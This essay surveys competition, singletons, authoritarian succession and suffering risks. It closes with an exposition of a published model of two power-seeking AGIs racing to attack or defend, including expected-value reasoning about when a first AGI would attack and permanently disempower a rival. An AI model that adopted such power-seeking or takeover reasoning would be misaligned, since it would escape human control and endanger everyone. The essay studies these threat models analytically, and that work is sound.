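In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) calls the present an "age of spandrels". In biology, a spandrel is a by-product of evolution that has no use of its own, and Tomasik thinks most art, science and social norms are roughly like this. He also thinks concern for the powerless would probably fade if Malthusian conditions returned.

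### The race to the frontier

Hanson's 1998 model of space colonisation describes one such competition. Ships land at a star and start a colony, which grows and launches its own ships. A colony that waits longer can build more ships, but they fall behind those that left other colonies earlier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that colonists travel 10 light years at a time at a tenth of the speed of light, so each flight takes 100 years. One culture stays 100 years at each star before moving on, and another stays 1,000 years to build cities. The first therefore advances 10 light years every 200 years, and the second every 1,100. After 100,000 years, the first has travelled 5,000 light years and the second about 910. If stars were spread evenly in all directions, the second culture would have reached only 0.6 percent of the volume that the first had, and it would have found most of the stars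 it reached already taken.

Colonists can't leave as early as they like, because a young colony can build only a few ships and many ships are lost on the way. Let *x* be the distance between stops, *T* the time from one landing to the next, *N* the number of ships a colony launches, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive on average. At the frontier, colonists maximize *x*/*T* while keeping *N*/*A* at 1 or more.

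In the typical solution, each frontier colony has exactly one surviving successor (*N*/*A* = 1). If each had two, some colonists could leave slightly earlier with fewer ships, pull ahead without dying out, and become the new frontier. All the growth at each star therefore goes to replacing ships lost between stars. If only one ship in a thousand survives, a frontier colony builds and launches a thousand ships to produce one successor.

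Most colonised space ends up far behind the frontier, but Hanson doesn't expect colonists there to be less hurried. They descend from people at the frontier, and if they keep their ancestors' goals, they rush to catch up and build nothing that lasts. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched, since colonists in a hurry ignore any resource that takes a long time to exploit. He suggests this could explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and starlight even if a wave of colonists has already passed through our part of space.

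The model also assumes that technology no longer changes, and Hanson lists other omissions, including property rights, coordination among colonies, and slower waves of colonists with different goals. Slower waves could matter a lot, because a second wave moving at 79 percent of the speed of the first would still cover about half of its volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49) and could live on resources that the first colonists were too hurried to use.

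Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model has many because its settlement distances are short, while ships that travel very long distances would produce only a few. To cover a billion light years, colonists who stop every 10 light years need 100 million generations, but those who stop every 100 million light years need ten. In ten generations, a small advantage in speed would barely change the mix of colonists, so the founders' goals would be much more likely to survive.

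### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what this kind of competition might do to minds. He described two futures in which technology keeps improving but life loses what made it valuable. Both involve uploaded human minds that can copy and edit themselves.

In one scenario, uploaded minds find it cheaper to buy mental skills than to maintain their own. An upload pays a specialised program to do its arithmetic, then does the same with other skills. Standard parts work together better than personal ones, so minds increasingly consist of standard parts. Eventually there may be a rich and complicated economy in which no one is conscious. This assumes that the work doesn't require consciousness, and nobody knows whether it does.

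In the other future, the agents may still be conscious, but they do nothing except work. Humans enjoy jokes, games, dancing and friendship because these once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, sometimes by showing off abilities that are hard to fake. If future agents have more efficient ways to prove their abilities, those who give up such activities will do better than those who keep them. The survivors might not be unhappy. Assadi mentions that selection could make digital workers either enjoy their work more or fear failure more.

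Bostrom argued that only a singleton could prevent such outcomes. A community could forbid its members to become pure growth-seekers, or tax those who do and subsidise everyone else, but either policy would work permanently only if it covered everyone. Suppose half the members would grow at 2.0 percent a year and half at 1.9, and taxes make both halves grow at 1.95 percent. Selection then stops inside the community, but outsiders who all grow at 2.0 percent and start with 1 percent of resources will hold half of all resources in about 9,400 years.

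A singleton need not be a world government. Bostrom's term also covers some arrangements that Assadi would call multilateral coordination, such as a self-enforcing moral code, so their disagreement about these is mostly over words. They disagree in substance about defence, which Assadi thinks could let a community keep its way of life even if outsiders grow faster.

### Three ways to stop the pressure

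Assadi's first safeguard against an evolutionary future is a world government. Failing that, it is strong coordination among many powers, and failing that, a strong defensive advantage. He finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future without at least one of the three.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban a practice that helps its users compete but leads to an outcome nobody wants. It could still allow competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as firms competing for customers or politicians for votes, which Assadi doesn't include in this category. He also excludes a compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied, as long as the powers could have accepted it as a bargain at the start.

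His example of coordination without a government is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered places. Each fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved one place along every day, so everybody got a turn at the best spots. The fishers checked on each other, and no outside authority had to enforce the rules.

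The world's powers would find this harder than fishers in neighbouring boats do, because they can't see each other's work as easily. States could leave large sums with a third party as security for keeping a treaty, or rivals could build machines together to enforce one. Assadi doubts that rivals could trust such machines, and gives the example of a 2015 programming competition. Entrants had to write software for an imaginary disarmament treaty that looked trustworthy to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes.

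Assadi's example of a strong defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Before ships could reach them, no farming society could compete with the hunter-gatherers there, and some of them still live in much the same way today. Something similar might happen in space, where the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years. A group of agents could compete as hard as anyone until its territory is safe, and only then start to live as it prefers. But its members might have to give up a great deal for the sake of a very distant future, and Assadi isn't sure they would.

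The three safeguards also give a way to calculate a probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Multiplying invented values of 70, 60 and 50 percent gives 21 percent. A 20 percent chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to AI systems lowers this to about 17 percent. Someone who thinks each safeguard is 80 percent likely, even when the earlier ones have failed, still gets 0.8 percent. Assadi wants to show that a person needs several very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility, and he doesn't defend any particular figure.

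The safeguards could also fail in ways the product doesn't include. A world government might not use its power to stop competition, and competition could resume each time one civilisation meets another. The greater-than sign allows for these failures, but it is correct only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three safeguards are missing.

### Is the list complete?

Hanson predicted in blog posts that humanity would end up living near subsistence. In response, Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* (2009) listed six ways humanity might avoid this. The list was made for a slightly different purpose, but it provides a test.

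| Scenario | How it keeps people above subsistence | Does it stop competition from shaping the future? |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One power limits population everywhere | It can |
| Strong security | Communities limit their own numbers and keep invaders out | Yes, within each community |
| Non-human capital | Nations that raise too many people and build too few machines lose power | No, competition itself favours smaller, richer populations |
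| Unlimited growth | The economy always grows faster than the population | Not by itself |
| Selfish memes | Ideas spread by making people spend on the ideas instead of on children | No, the ideas compete |
| Recurring disasters | War, disease or something else keeps numbers down | No |

The singleton and strong security correspond to two of Assadi's safeguards. The other four show that a world without any safeguard may still be rich, but they leave nobody in charge of its direction. For example, a world full of ideas that persuade people not to have children could be a comfortable one that almost nobody would have chosen.

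In the discussion below Dai's list, Hanson granted that strong security might allow high incomes in nations that limited their populations, but said it wouldn't ensure a high median income for the world. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 communities own equal territories that nobody can take from them. In each of 900 communities, 100 people live at subsistence, and in each of the other 100, ten people live ten times as well. The richer communities own 10 percent of the land but contain only about 1 percent of the people, so the median person lives at subsistence. Whether this is a failure depends on what one hoped to protect. One reply to Hanson pointed out that a single person with half the world's income could alone preserve much of nature, even if everyone else lived at subsistence.

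Dai has since become more pessimistic and no longer finds most scenarios without a singleton very plausible or attractive. Dai worries that a Malthusian world would contain an astronomical number of agents with almost nothing to spare, whose lives might be worse than not existing.

How alarming selection looks depends most on whether property is secure. The economics site Econlib (2009) replied to Hanson that poverty wouldn't be forced on anyone. In his scenario, our descendants would have many children because they cared about children far more than we do, and an unusual descendant who wanted another kind of life could still afford it. That is true if laws, agreements or physical defenses stop others from taking the unusual descendant's property. An old way of life could then continue among a tiny minority for as long as its members like, but without such protection the majority will eventually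 want the minority's land and be able to take it.

More seriously, Assadi's list omits the possibility that competition may continue without changing what agents want. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Tomasik quotes at length, argued in 2013 that evolution doesn't really favour selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather and defend resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves, so both will compete in the same way and use the resources for their own goals later. On this view, selection favours patience, because patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about the far future work to influence it.

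In the example of the two growth rates, the music lovers lose because they spend 0.1 percent a year on music now. If they saved that money until the competition was over, they would grow at 2.0 percent like everyone else and lose no share. Space colonists could similarly race to the frontier first and then build good societies at the stars behind them once nobody could take those stars. That would make Hanson's result less bleak, since only the leading ships would need to behave like his colonists.

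Under this plan, the music lovers never hear any music if the competition never ends. They also have to pass on a taste for music to descendants who never use it, which may slow their lineage's growth. If checking each new generation for loyalty slowed growth by only 0.01 percentage points a year, a lineage that started with half of all resources would fall to 1 percent in about 47,000 years, less time than light takes to cross our galaxy. Digital minds might avoid most of this slowdown if they can copy their goals exactly, so the argument depends partly on engineering that doesn't exist yet.

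Tomasik accepts that patience could keep some altruists in the competition but doubts that they would win it. Rich egoists invest for the long term too, and an egoist who expects to live for a billion years cares about the distant future as much as any altruist. He also thinks that few people are kind as part of a long-term plan, and that selection could remove the emotions behind much of today's kindness. His best guess is that altruists will remain a minority among the powerful, roughly as they are now.

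Assadi's safeguards therefore seem to be a fairly complete list of ways to remove competitive pressure, but pressure doesn't always lead to an evolutionary future. There may be too few generations, patient agents may keep their goals, or competition may produce something most people would have chosen anyway. A planner can add a fourth factor for the chance that none of these happens. An invented value of 0.6 lowers the figure of 0.21 to about 0.13. The original product is a lower bound only if the planner sets the fourth factor to 1.

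### Which conflicts to expect

Races are the most typical conflict at this end of the scale, because no rule determines who owns a new resource. Suppose an unclaimed asteroid is worth 100, entering the race for it costs 9, and every entrant has the same chance of winning. With eleven entrants, each can expect to win about 9.1 on average, so entering is still worthwhile. A twelfth has no reason to enter, because the average would fall to about 8.3. The eleven racers together spend 99 to win a prize of 100, so competition uses up nearly all of the asteroid's value even though nobody attacks anybody.

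Agents can also live off each other. Tomasik describes how some organisms evolved to eat others and some to live on them as parasites. Neither strategy can take over completely, since predators and parasites need victims, and most organisms remain victims. Among powerful agents, the equivalents might be raiding a neighbour's energy supply or secretly using its computers. Every agent then has to devote some resources to defence, even if it is never robbed.

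Cooperation will also appear without anyone enforcing it. In Tomasik's account, animals that returned favours tended to do better than completely selfish ones, and single cells joined into bodies. He expects powerful agents to keep helping each other for the same reason. This makes a world of isolated pure replicators, which Technically Exists proposed as the opposite of a singleton, seem more like an extreme case than a likely future. But exchange protects only those with something to offer, and Tomasik is much less sure that anyone will care about animals or other powerless minds.

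Alliances among powerful agents are likely to keep changing. Suppose three agents divide 90, and any two of them can overpower the third. If A and B take 45 each, C can offer B 50 and keep 40, which leaves both better off. A, who now has nothing, can then make C a better offer. Under any division, some pair can gain by changing it, because preventing this would require each pair to have at least 90 between them, and the three shares would then total at least 135. If the agents can't make binding agreements, they may keep changing sides indefinitely, and each time they do, bargaining could fail in the ways that lead to war.

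Conquest is also difficult when weaker agents can combine against the strongest. If three agents have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the strongest can defeat either of the others alone but not both together. With hundreds of agents, no single agent is likely to be strong enough to impose one religion on everybody or fight a world war. This advantage comes from the number of agents rather than the lack of agreements, because two hostile blocs are at the same level of the scale and could fight such a war.

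Having many agents also gives no protection if each can do enormous damage alone. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.01 percent chance per year of releasing something that kills everyone, the total risk is about 9.5 percent a year. Drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, Phil Torres argues in the magazine Nautilus that colonising space could raise the probability of human annihilation. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture of lawless conflict largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The danger depends largely on whether weapons can cross the distances between colonies faster than defences improve, because if they can't, a war at one star may never reach the next.

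## Conflict that remains under a single controlling agent

Races and wars between competitors would stop if only one top-level agent were left. This is partly true by definition, because a rival able to fight a singleton on equal terms would threaten its supremacy, which Bostrom's definition rules out. If a world government split and its two halves fought for ten years, historians could say afterwards that it had never been a singleton, though the people living under it would have had no easy way to know.

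The definition also allows a lot of violence. A singleton must be able to stop a war between two of its provinces, but it doesn't have to do so. Its power begins only once it has formed and ends at the edge of its domain, so wars can still occur over its creation and at its borders. The table lists the kinds of conflict that remain at the top two levels of the scale.

| Conflict | Single agent | Many agents under one enforced order |
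|---|---|---|
| Over who forms it | The winner may take everything | Founders can bargain over a constitution |
| Preventive war against it | Tempting for rivals who expect to lose everything | Less tempting for rivals who expect a share |
| Factions | Only if its parts come to want different things | Normal, and dangerous if a faction has its own forces |
| Succession | When the agent replaces or redesigns itself | When an important office becomes vacant |
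| Repression | Of anyone left without influence | Of minorities, or of everyone outside the government |
| Distant parts | Copies may drift apart | Provinces may break away |
| Outside civilisations | Possible | Possible |

### Fighting over who forms it

Agents competing to form a singleton have reason to put far more resources into winning than they would in most rivalries, where the loser survives to compete again, because the winner can make its victory permanent.

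In a standard model from the economist Gordon Tullock, two contenders each choose how much to spend, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*, each does best by spending (*W* − *L*)/4, so the smaller the gap between the two payoffs, the less they spend. For example, if the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, each spends 25, and the contest uses up half the prize. If the winner gets 60 and the loser is sure of 40, each spends only 5. The spending could be money or risks that a contender takes with safety.

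The loser's share is hard to guarantee because no higher authority can make a singleton keep a promise. A constitution might guarantee that share by leaving the loser's supporters in charge of some of the courts or armed forces. This would create an enforced order with many agents, which rivals probably have less reason to fight over than over a single agent.

A power that expects to lose may attack before the contest is over. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to respond this way if a rival seeks dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals if it keeps control and everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the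 project whatever the builder intends, and the threat of a cyberattack might be enough to stop it.

A reply, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls the proposal compelling but argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Sabotage often only delays a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. If each act of sabotage delayed a project by one year and had a 3 percent chance of starting a war, ten years of delay would carry about a 26 percent risk of war.

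*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push states towards such a war over artificial general intelligence. Another version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and finds war unlikely in absolute terms. Preventive attacks seem more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly than when its rivals want to prevent one. If so, the period just after one power succeeds deserves at least as much attention as the race before it. The closest historical case is mildly reassuring, because the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although some Americans wanted it to.

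### Factions and succession

Modern dictatorships are a well-studied case of rulers with no authority above them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted how authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths and constitutional exits such as elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Of the 303 cases where he could establish how the leader lost office, 205, or 68 percent, were removals by insiders from the leader's own circle, government or security forces. Popular uprisings removed 32 leaders, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

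Because peaceful exits are missing, these figures can't give the chance that a particular dictator will face a coup. Svolik also uses "coup" for any forced removal by insiders, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Other datasets have different counts. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, one has only about 145 irregular leader exits from 1945 to 2015, and another has 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024. But coups account for more than half of the exits in the smaller dataset too, so the main finding doesn't seem to depend on Svolik's definition.

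Svolik attributes the pattern to the bargain at the centre of most dictatorships. A dictator rarely controls enough resources to rule alone, so he shares power with generals, party leaders or rich families. No independent authority can enforce their agreement, and violence is always possible. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy when it exists between states. A world government would have the same problem if several of its members had their own armed forces.

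The allies' only protection is the threat to remove the dictator, and he can weaken it gradually. Suppose the allies will risk a revolt only if its chance of success is at least 50 percent. They start at 60 percent and lose 5 points each time he takes a little more power. They would still be willing to revolt after two such moves, but not after a third. If they can't tell an ordinary appointment from a power grab, they may well wait too long. Svolik calls a ruler whose allies no longer dare to revolt an established autocrat. He expects such rulers to be rare, though they appear in every kind of dictatorship. They usually lose power for reasons that have little to do with their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein.

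On the coordination scale, a ruler who defeats all his allies moves his world from an enforced order towards a single agent. Councils and committees can slow this move if they meet regularly under formal rules, because members can then see when the leader breaks them. Svolik's examples include the Politburo Standing Committee in China and the junta in Pinochet's Chile.

Disputes over succession can begin long before a ruler dies. Hafez al-Asad of Syria prepared his son Basil to succeed him, but Basil died in a car accident in 1994. The family then recalled his brother Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London, and Hafez spent his last years eliminating people who might have challenged Bashar. Naming an heir early is also risky, because the heir may not want to wait for the ruler to die.

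How a ruler holds power also affects the succession. *Fireside Friday* (2021), a post on a history blog, contrasts ancient kings with the tyrants of Greek cities. Longstanding traditions limited what a king could do, while a tyrant was freer to kill prominent citizens and often did. Their records in managing succession were also very different. Aristotle observed that tyrannies were usually short, and the longest he knew of, at Sicyon, lasted a hundred years. A world government whose leader could overrule everyone might therefore still collapse into civil war when the leader died if there were no accepted way to choose a successor.

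The economist Bryan Caplan, in a summary of his work on Econlib (2005), called succession the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. A regime that isolated its future leaders completely would fall dangerously behind its rivals, but contact with freer countries weakens those leaders' belief in the system. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries to weaken that belief. Its future leaders might all be loyal to the system, but they could still fight over which of them should run it.

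### Rulers that do not die

Svolik's figures apply to machines only where his explanation does. A dictator needs generals because he can't command every soldier himself. A machine that ran its own factories and weapons directly would have no generals who could turn on it, so we could learn almost nothing about it from the rate of coups in human governments. If the machine depended on human officials or on other machines with their own goals, it would face the same risk as a dictator. The practical test for this risk is whether anyone inside the system controls something that the centre needs and can't quickly replace.

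The absence of foreign states would lower the risk of a coup in some ways and raise it in others. Plotters could not get money or refuge from abroad, but factions that now stay together because an enemy might exploit their quarrel would have less reason to do so. The coup rates of national governments therefore can't simply be applied to a world government.

Institutions can outlive their members, but they still have to fill offices and interpret old rules. A world court with a permanent constitution could split over who appoints its judges, even if everyone accepted the whole text. Whether the dispute turned violent would depend on who commanded the police.

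A machine might avoid succession altogether. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that a dictator could direct an AI system to pursue his goals after his death and use digital error correction to keep those goals constant. Suppose a stored goal has a one-in-a-million chance each year of changing by accident. Over a million years, it has about a 63 percent chance of changing. If the machine keeps three copies and restores any copy that differs from the other two, an error survives only when two copies fail in the same year, and the risk over a million years falls to about three in a million.

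This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and it covers only accidents. Copies don't protect against a deliberate change, or against a goal that is stored intact but has no clear meaning in a new situation. For example, an order to "protect the nation" would be hard to apply after most of the nation's citizens had copied their minds onto computers. To become more capable, a machine also has to build a better version of itself and trust it with all its power, which makes each new version a succession.

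### Repression

Subjects can resist a ruler even when they have no chance of taking his place. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere in the country. The crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries and then sent in the security forces, but protests spread and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and a military court soon had him shot.

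An army of machines might not refuse orders. 80,000 Hours warns that autonomous weapons could let one person control whole armies, while surveillance and lie detection could expose opponents before they organise. Open conflict would then be less common, because people rarely revolt when they expect to fail, but people's lives could still be worse. 80,000 Hours estimates that totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years.

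A ruler who is safe from revolt may also have less reason to give people a say in government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and concentrate power when the elites are. Because these threats can change institutions even if no revolt happens, they tested this by estimating the risks of revolution and coup, partly from the leader's health. By their argument, a world government that feared only its own generals would tend to become more autocratic.

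A single controlling agent can repress others unless it has absorbed every other mind. If billions of people live under it without influence, they can suffer as much as the subjects of any dictator, and they have no faction inside the government to appeal to.

### Control over distance

A singleton that spreads across space will become unable to give orders in time. If a province is 100 light years from the capital, a question and its answer take 200 years. Suppose the province rebels. The capital hears about it after 100 years and sends a fleet at a tenth of the speed of light, which arrives 1,000 years later. If the province's economy has grown by 1 percent a year since the rebellion, it will be about 57,000 times larger when the fleet arrives, and the fleet's weapons will have been designed to fight the province as it was a thousand years earlier.

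Central control at this distance must rely on values or rules that the founders fixed before the settlers left. The settlers might share the capital's values so completely that they make the same decisions the capital would, without asking. Alternatively, a local garrison or machine could enforce a list of rules, but the capital can't correct a disloyal garrison any faster than a disloyal province.

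Rules also have to be applied to cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose every province must obey a ban on weapons that could destroy a planet, and two of them discover a new power source that could also be used as such a weapon. One province bans it and the other builds thousands. Neither has rebelled, but by the time the capital's ruling arrives, the second province may depend on the power source for most of its energy.

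Even rare changes in values add up over large domains. If 1,000 provinces each have a one in 100,000 chance each year of permanently changing their values, about 95 will have changed after 10,000 years. The domain remains a singleton only if the other provinces can and will stop one that breaks the rules.

Whether value drift leads to war depends on how easy defence is. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that if star systems are very easy to defend, whoever first holds them could in principle keep them indefinitely. The singleton then couldn't retake a region whose values had changed, but that region couldn't conquer its neighbours either. If attack were easier, the former parts of the singleton could end up fighting one another.

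Fast minds may face these problems over much shorter distances. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, which is short enough for a human government to run both the Earth and the Moon by telephone. To a digital mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, the same delay would feel like a month, so a machine with parts in both places might need rules fixed in advance for any decision those parts make at full speed.

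### Meetings with outside civilisations

A singleton that meets an equal becomes one of two top-level agents that start with no agreement between them. Each would also know very little about the other's strength, which makes it easier for both to expect to win.

The settlers who meet the strangers would probably be far from the capital. Suppose two civilisations 1,200 light years apart start to expand at the same time, each at half the speed of light. Their frontiers meet halfway after 1,200 years. The leading settlers on each side could see the first signs of the other's expansion in year 800, but that light would not reach the home worlds until year 1,200. Even if the home worlds sent orders immediately, the orders would not reach the border until year 1,800. For 600 years after the meeting, local settlers would decide whether there is a war, unless the founders gave them rules for meeting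 strangers.

After a long period without rivals, a singleton could be either weak or dangerous when it met outsiders. It might have stopped building weapons thousands of years earlier, but it could also commit its whole domain to a war without having to persuade any allies. Astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation, so the first outsiders could well be descendants of people who left before the singleton formed.

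### Harm without an opponent

A singleton can cause enormous suffering without fighting anyone. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) covers risks of astronomical suffering, far beyond all that exists today, and divides them by cause into agential, incidental and natural risks. Coordination affects each type differently.

**Agential** suffering occurs because someone wants to cause it, for example out of sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge. War makes all three worse, and powers in an escalating conflict may threaten terrible outcomes to force the other side to yield. A singleton removes wars and threats between top-level agents, and if it enforces laws, they can also restrain ordinary sadists. But if the singleton itself is cruel, nobody can stop it. Baumann is especially worried about powerful people with malevolent personalities, and gives Hitler and Stalin as examples.

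**Incidental** suffering is a by-product. Baumann's present-day example is factory farming, where the cheapest way to produce meat makes animals suffer, though nobody needs them to. Future examples might include experiments on artificial minds that can feel pain, or simulations that an AI system runs to predict what others will do.

Coordination helps here when competition stops people from choosing a kinder method. Suppose such a method raises a farmer's costs from 100 to 105. A farmer who adopts it alone may lose all his customers, but if a law requires everyone to adopt it, prices rise by about 5 percent and no farmer falls behind. Baumann's definition also includes agents who don't care about the suffering at all. A singleton that didn't care would run painful experiments even without competitors, and it might run more of them because it could use the resources of its whole domain. But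 it might have less need to predict rivals, so some kinds of simulation could become rarer.

**Natural** suffering involves no powerful agent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and the same could be true on many other planets. Ending a war between governments doesn't help these animals. A singleton that wanted to help them might have the resources to do so on a scale that no single country could manage. Baumann thinks natural risks are generally less worrying than the others, partly because nobody has observed alien life. If a peaceful singleton brought wild animals to thousands of new planets to make those planets more like Earth, he would count the animals' suffering as incidental.

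## Estimating which level will come about and whether it will last

How much a planner should worry about the dangers of a singleton depends partly on how likely one is to form. Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, and he considers it more likely true than not. The hypothesis sets no deadline, so it would still be true if independent powers competed for ten thousand years before uniting. Someone planning for the next fifty years needs a separate estimate for that period.

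### Why a singleton might form

Bostrom's first reason is the historical trend toward larger political units. People once lived in small bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have now added regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, the last step is a single unit.

This trend may not continue, though, and it has partly reversed. Around 1920, the British Empire covered almost a quarter of the world's land, while the largest state today, Russia, covers about 11 percent. The United Nations had 51 members when it began and now has 193. The newest units in the series, international institutions, also can't overrule the United States or China the way a nation state can overrule its cities. If the recent part of the trend continues, it might therefore produce many more institutions without producing a singleton.

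His second reason is that technologies such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could help a central power find challengers early. But Bostrom also expects cryptography to make some singletons harder to form, especially those that rely on strong central control, because people could hide more of their lives and business from the central power. Strong defences would have a similar effect, because surveillance is of little use to a government that can't enter the province it is watching.

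Support for a singleton could also grow if global problems worsened, and a catastrophe might speed this up, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Gordeeva found this route unreliable. The Second World War led to the Security Council, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments tightened control over migration and national feeling grew. She also looked for a slower route, like Europe's, where officials of the common institutions gradually became attached to them and pushed for closer union. Her 2013 survey found no such change among UN officials, who mostly wanted to keep things as they were.

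Gordeeva concluded that there would almost certainly be no world government in the foreseeable future, and that a balance between several blocs was more likely. One survey is weak evidence for near certainty. Her conclusion is also compatible with Bostrom's, because he sets no date and a world government is only one kind of singleton. Another is a machine that overpowers every rival, which wouldn't need the support of UN officials.

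Bostrom's remaining reason is that an agency with a decisive technological lead could keep everyone else behind. How long the lead must be depends on how quickly the leader can use it.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two power-seeking AGIs, one of which comes into existence before the other. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The model uses four lengths of time:

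- *Takeoff time* runs from the moment an AGI exists until it is acting freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- *Lag time* is how long after the first AGI the second one begins its takeoff.
- *Attack time* is how long an attack takes, counted from the end of takeoff.
- *Defence time* is how long a defence takes, counted in the same way.

By definition, an attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not finished its defence, and it fails against one that has. The first AGI attacks after takeoff time plus attack time. The second is safe after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so one AGI prevails if

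attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose takeoff takes 30 days, an attack takes 10 and a defence takes 4, and the second AGI appears 3 days after the first. The first AGI attacks on day 40, but the second has been safe since day 37, so both survive. If the lag is 90 days, the first AGI still attacks on day 40, but the second doesn't exist until day 90. With these values, the result changes at a lag of 6 days.

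If takeoff took 300 days instead of 30, the attack and the defence would both come 270 days later, and the winner would be the same. This is surprising, because debates about whether one AI could take over often focus on how fast takeoff will be. But takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both AGIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that making an AGI safe might put it at a disadvantage. If the first AGI's takeoff lasts 200 days for this reason and the second's lasts 115, a lag of 90 days shrinks to an effective lag of 5, and both survive.

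### From beliefs about time to a probability

Nobody knows these times, but a planner may have an opinion about which is longest. The first AGI prevails if the lag is longer than the attack. It also prevails if defence takes longer than the attack, even when the two AGIs start together. The three times can be ordered in six ways, and *The Polarity Problem* gives example probabilities for someone who expects a lag of months, attacks that take days and defences that take about half as long as attacks.

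| Longest | Middle | Shortest | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Attack | Defence | 0.70 | One prevails |
| Lag | Defence | Attack | 0.20 | One prevails |
| Defence | Attack | Lag | 0.01 | One prevails |
| Defence | Lag | Attack | 0.01 | One prevails |
| Attack | Lag | Defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack | Defence | Lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

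The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound because one AGI may also prevail in the last two rows, where attack time is the longest of the three. For example, if an attack takes 10 days, the lag is 7 days and a defence takes 4 days, one AGI prevails because the attack takes less time than the lag and defence combined. The probability that one AGI prevails is therefore between 0.92 and 1. This range describes the beliefs of this imaginary person and is not a forecast.

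A planner who can estimate an average and a standard deviation for each time can calculate the probability that one AGI prevails. In another of their examples, the lag averages 15, attack time 30 and defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. If the three are independent and normally distributed, lag plus defence minus attack averages −12, with a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4. One AGI prevails if the result is above zero, which has a probability of about 0.3 percent. Raising the average lag to 27 makes it 50 percent, and raising it to 39 makes it 99.7 percent. A planner who is unsure whether the lag is nearer 15 or 39 can therefore say very little about the outcome.

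Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be faster than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defender has only a 1% chance of repairing the flaw the attacker found. But a defender with enough resources to find and repair all 100 is safe, so heavy investment may favour defence.

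### What changes in a less simple model

The first AGI may decide not to attack its rival. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving the rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if its chance of success is above one third. If other agents would punish a failed attack severely enough to lower that outcome's value to −140, the AGI should attack only if its chance of success is above 83 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think AGIs would nearly always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

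An AGI may also not know whether it is first. If it prepares an attack while an earlier AGI is doing the same, it will be defenceless when the other one strikes. Uncertainty about who is ahead therefore makes defence more attractive. In Fearon's theory, by contrast, uncertainty about a rival's strength causes wars. The effects differ because Fearon's states are trying to agree on a deal, which the AGIs in this model can't do.

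If there are more than two AGIs, the first must defeat all the others to become the only one. If an attack takes 10 days, a defence takes 4, and the rivals lag by 3, 30 and 90 days, the attack fails against the closest rival and succeeds against the other two. Attacking several rivals at once may also take longer because the attacker must divide its resources.

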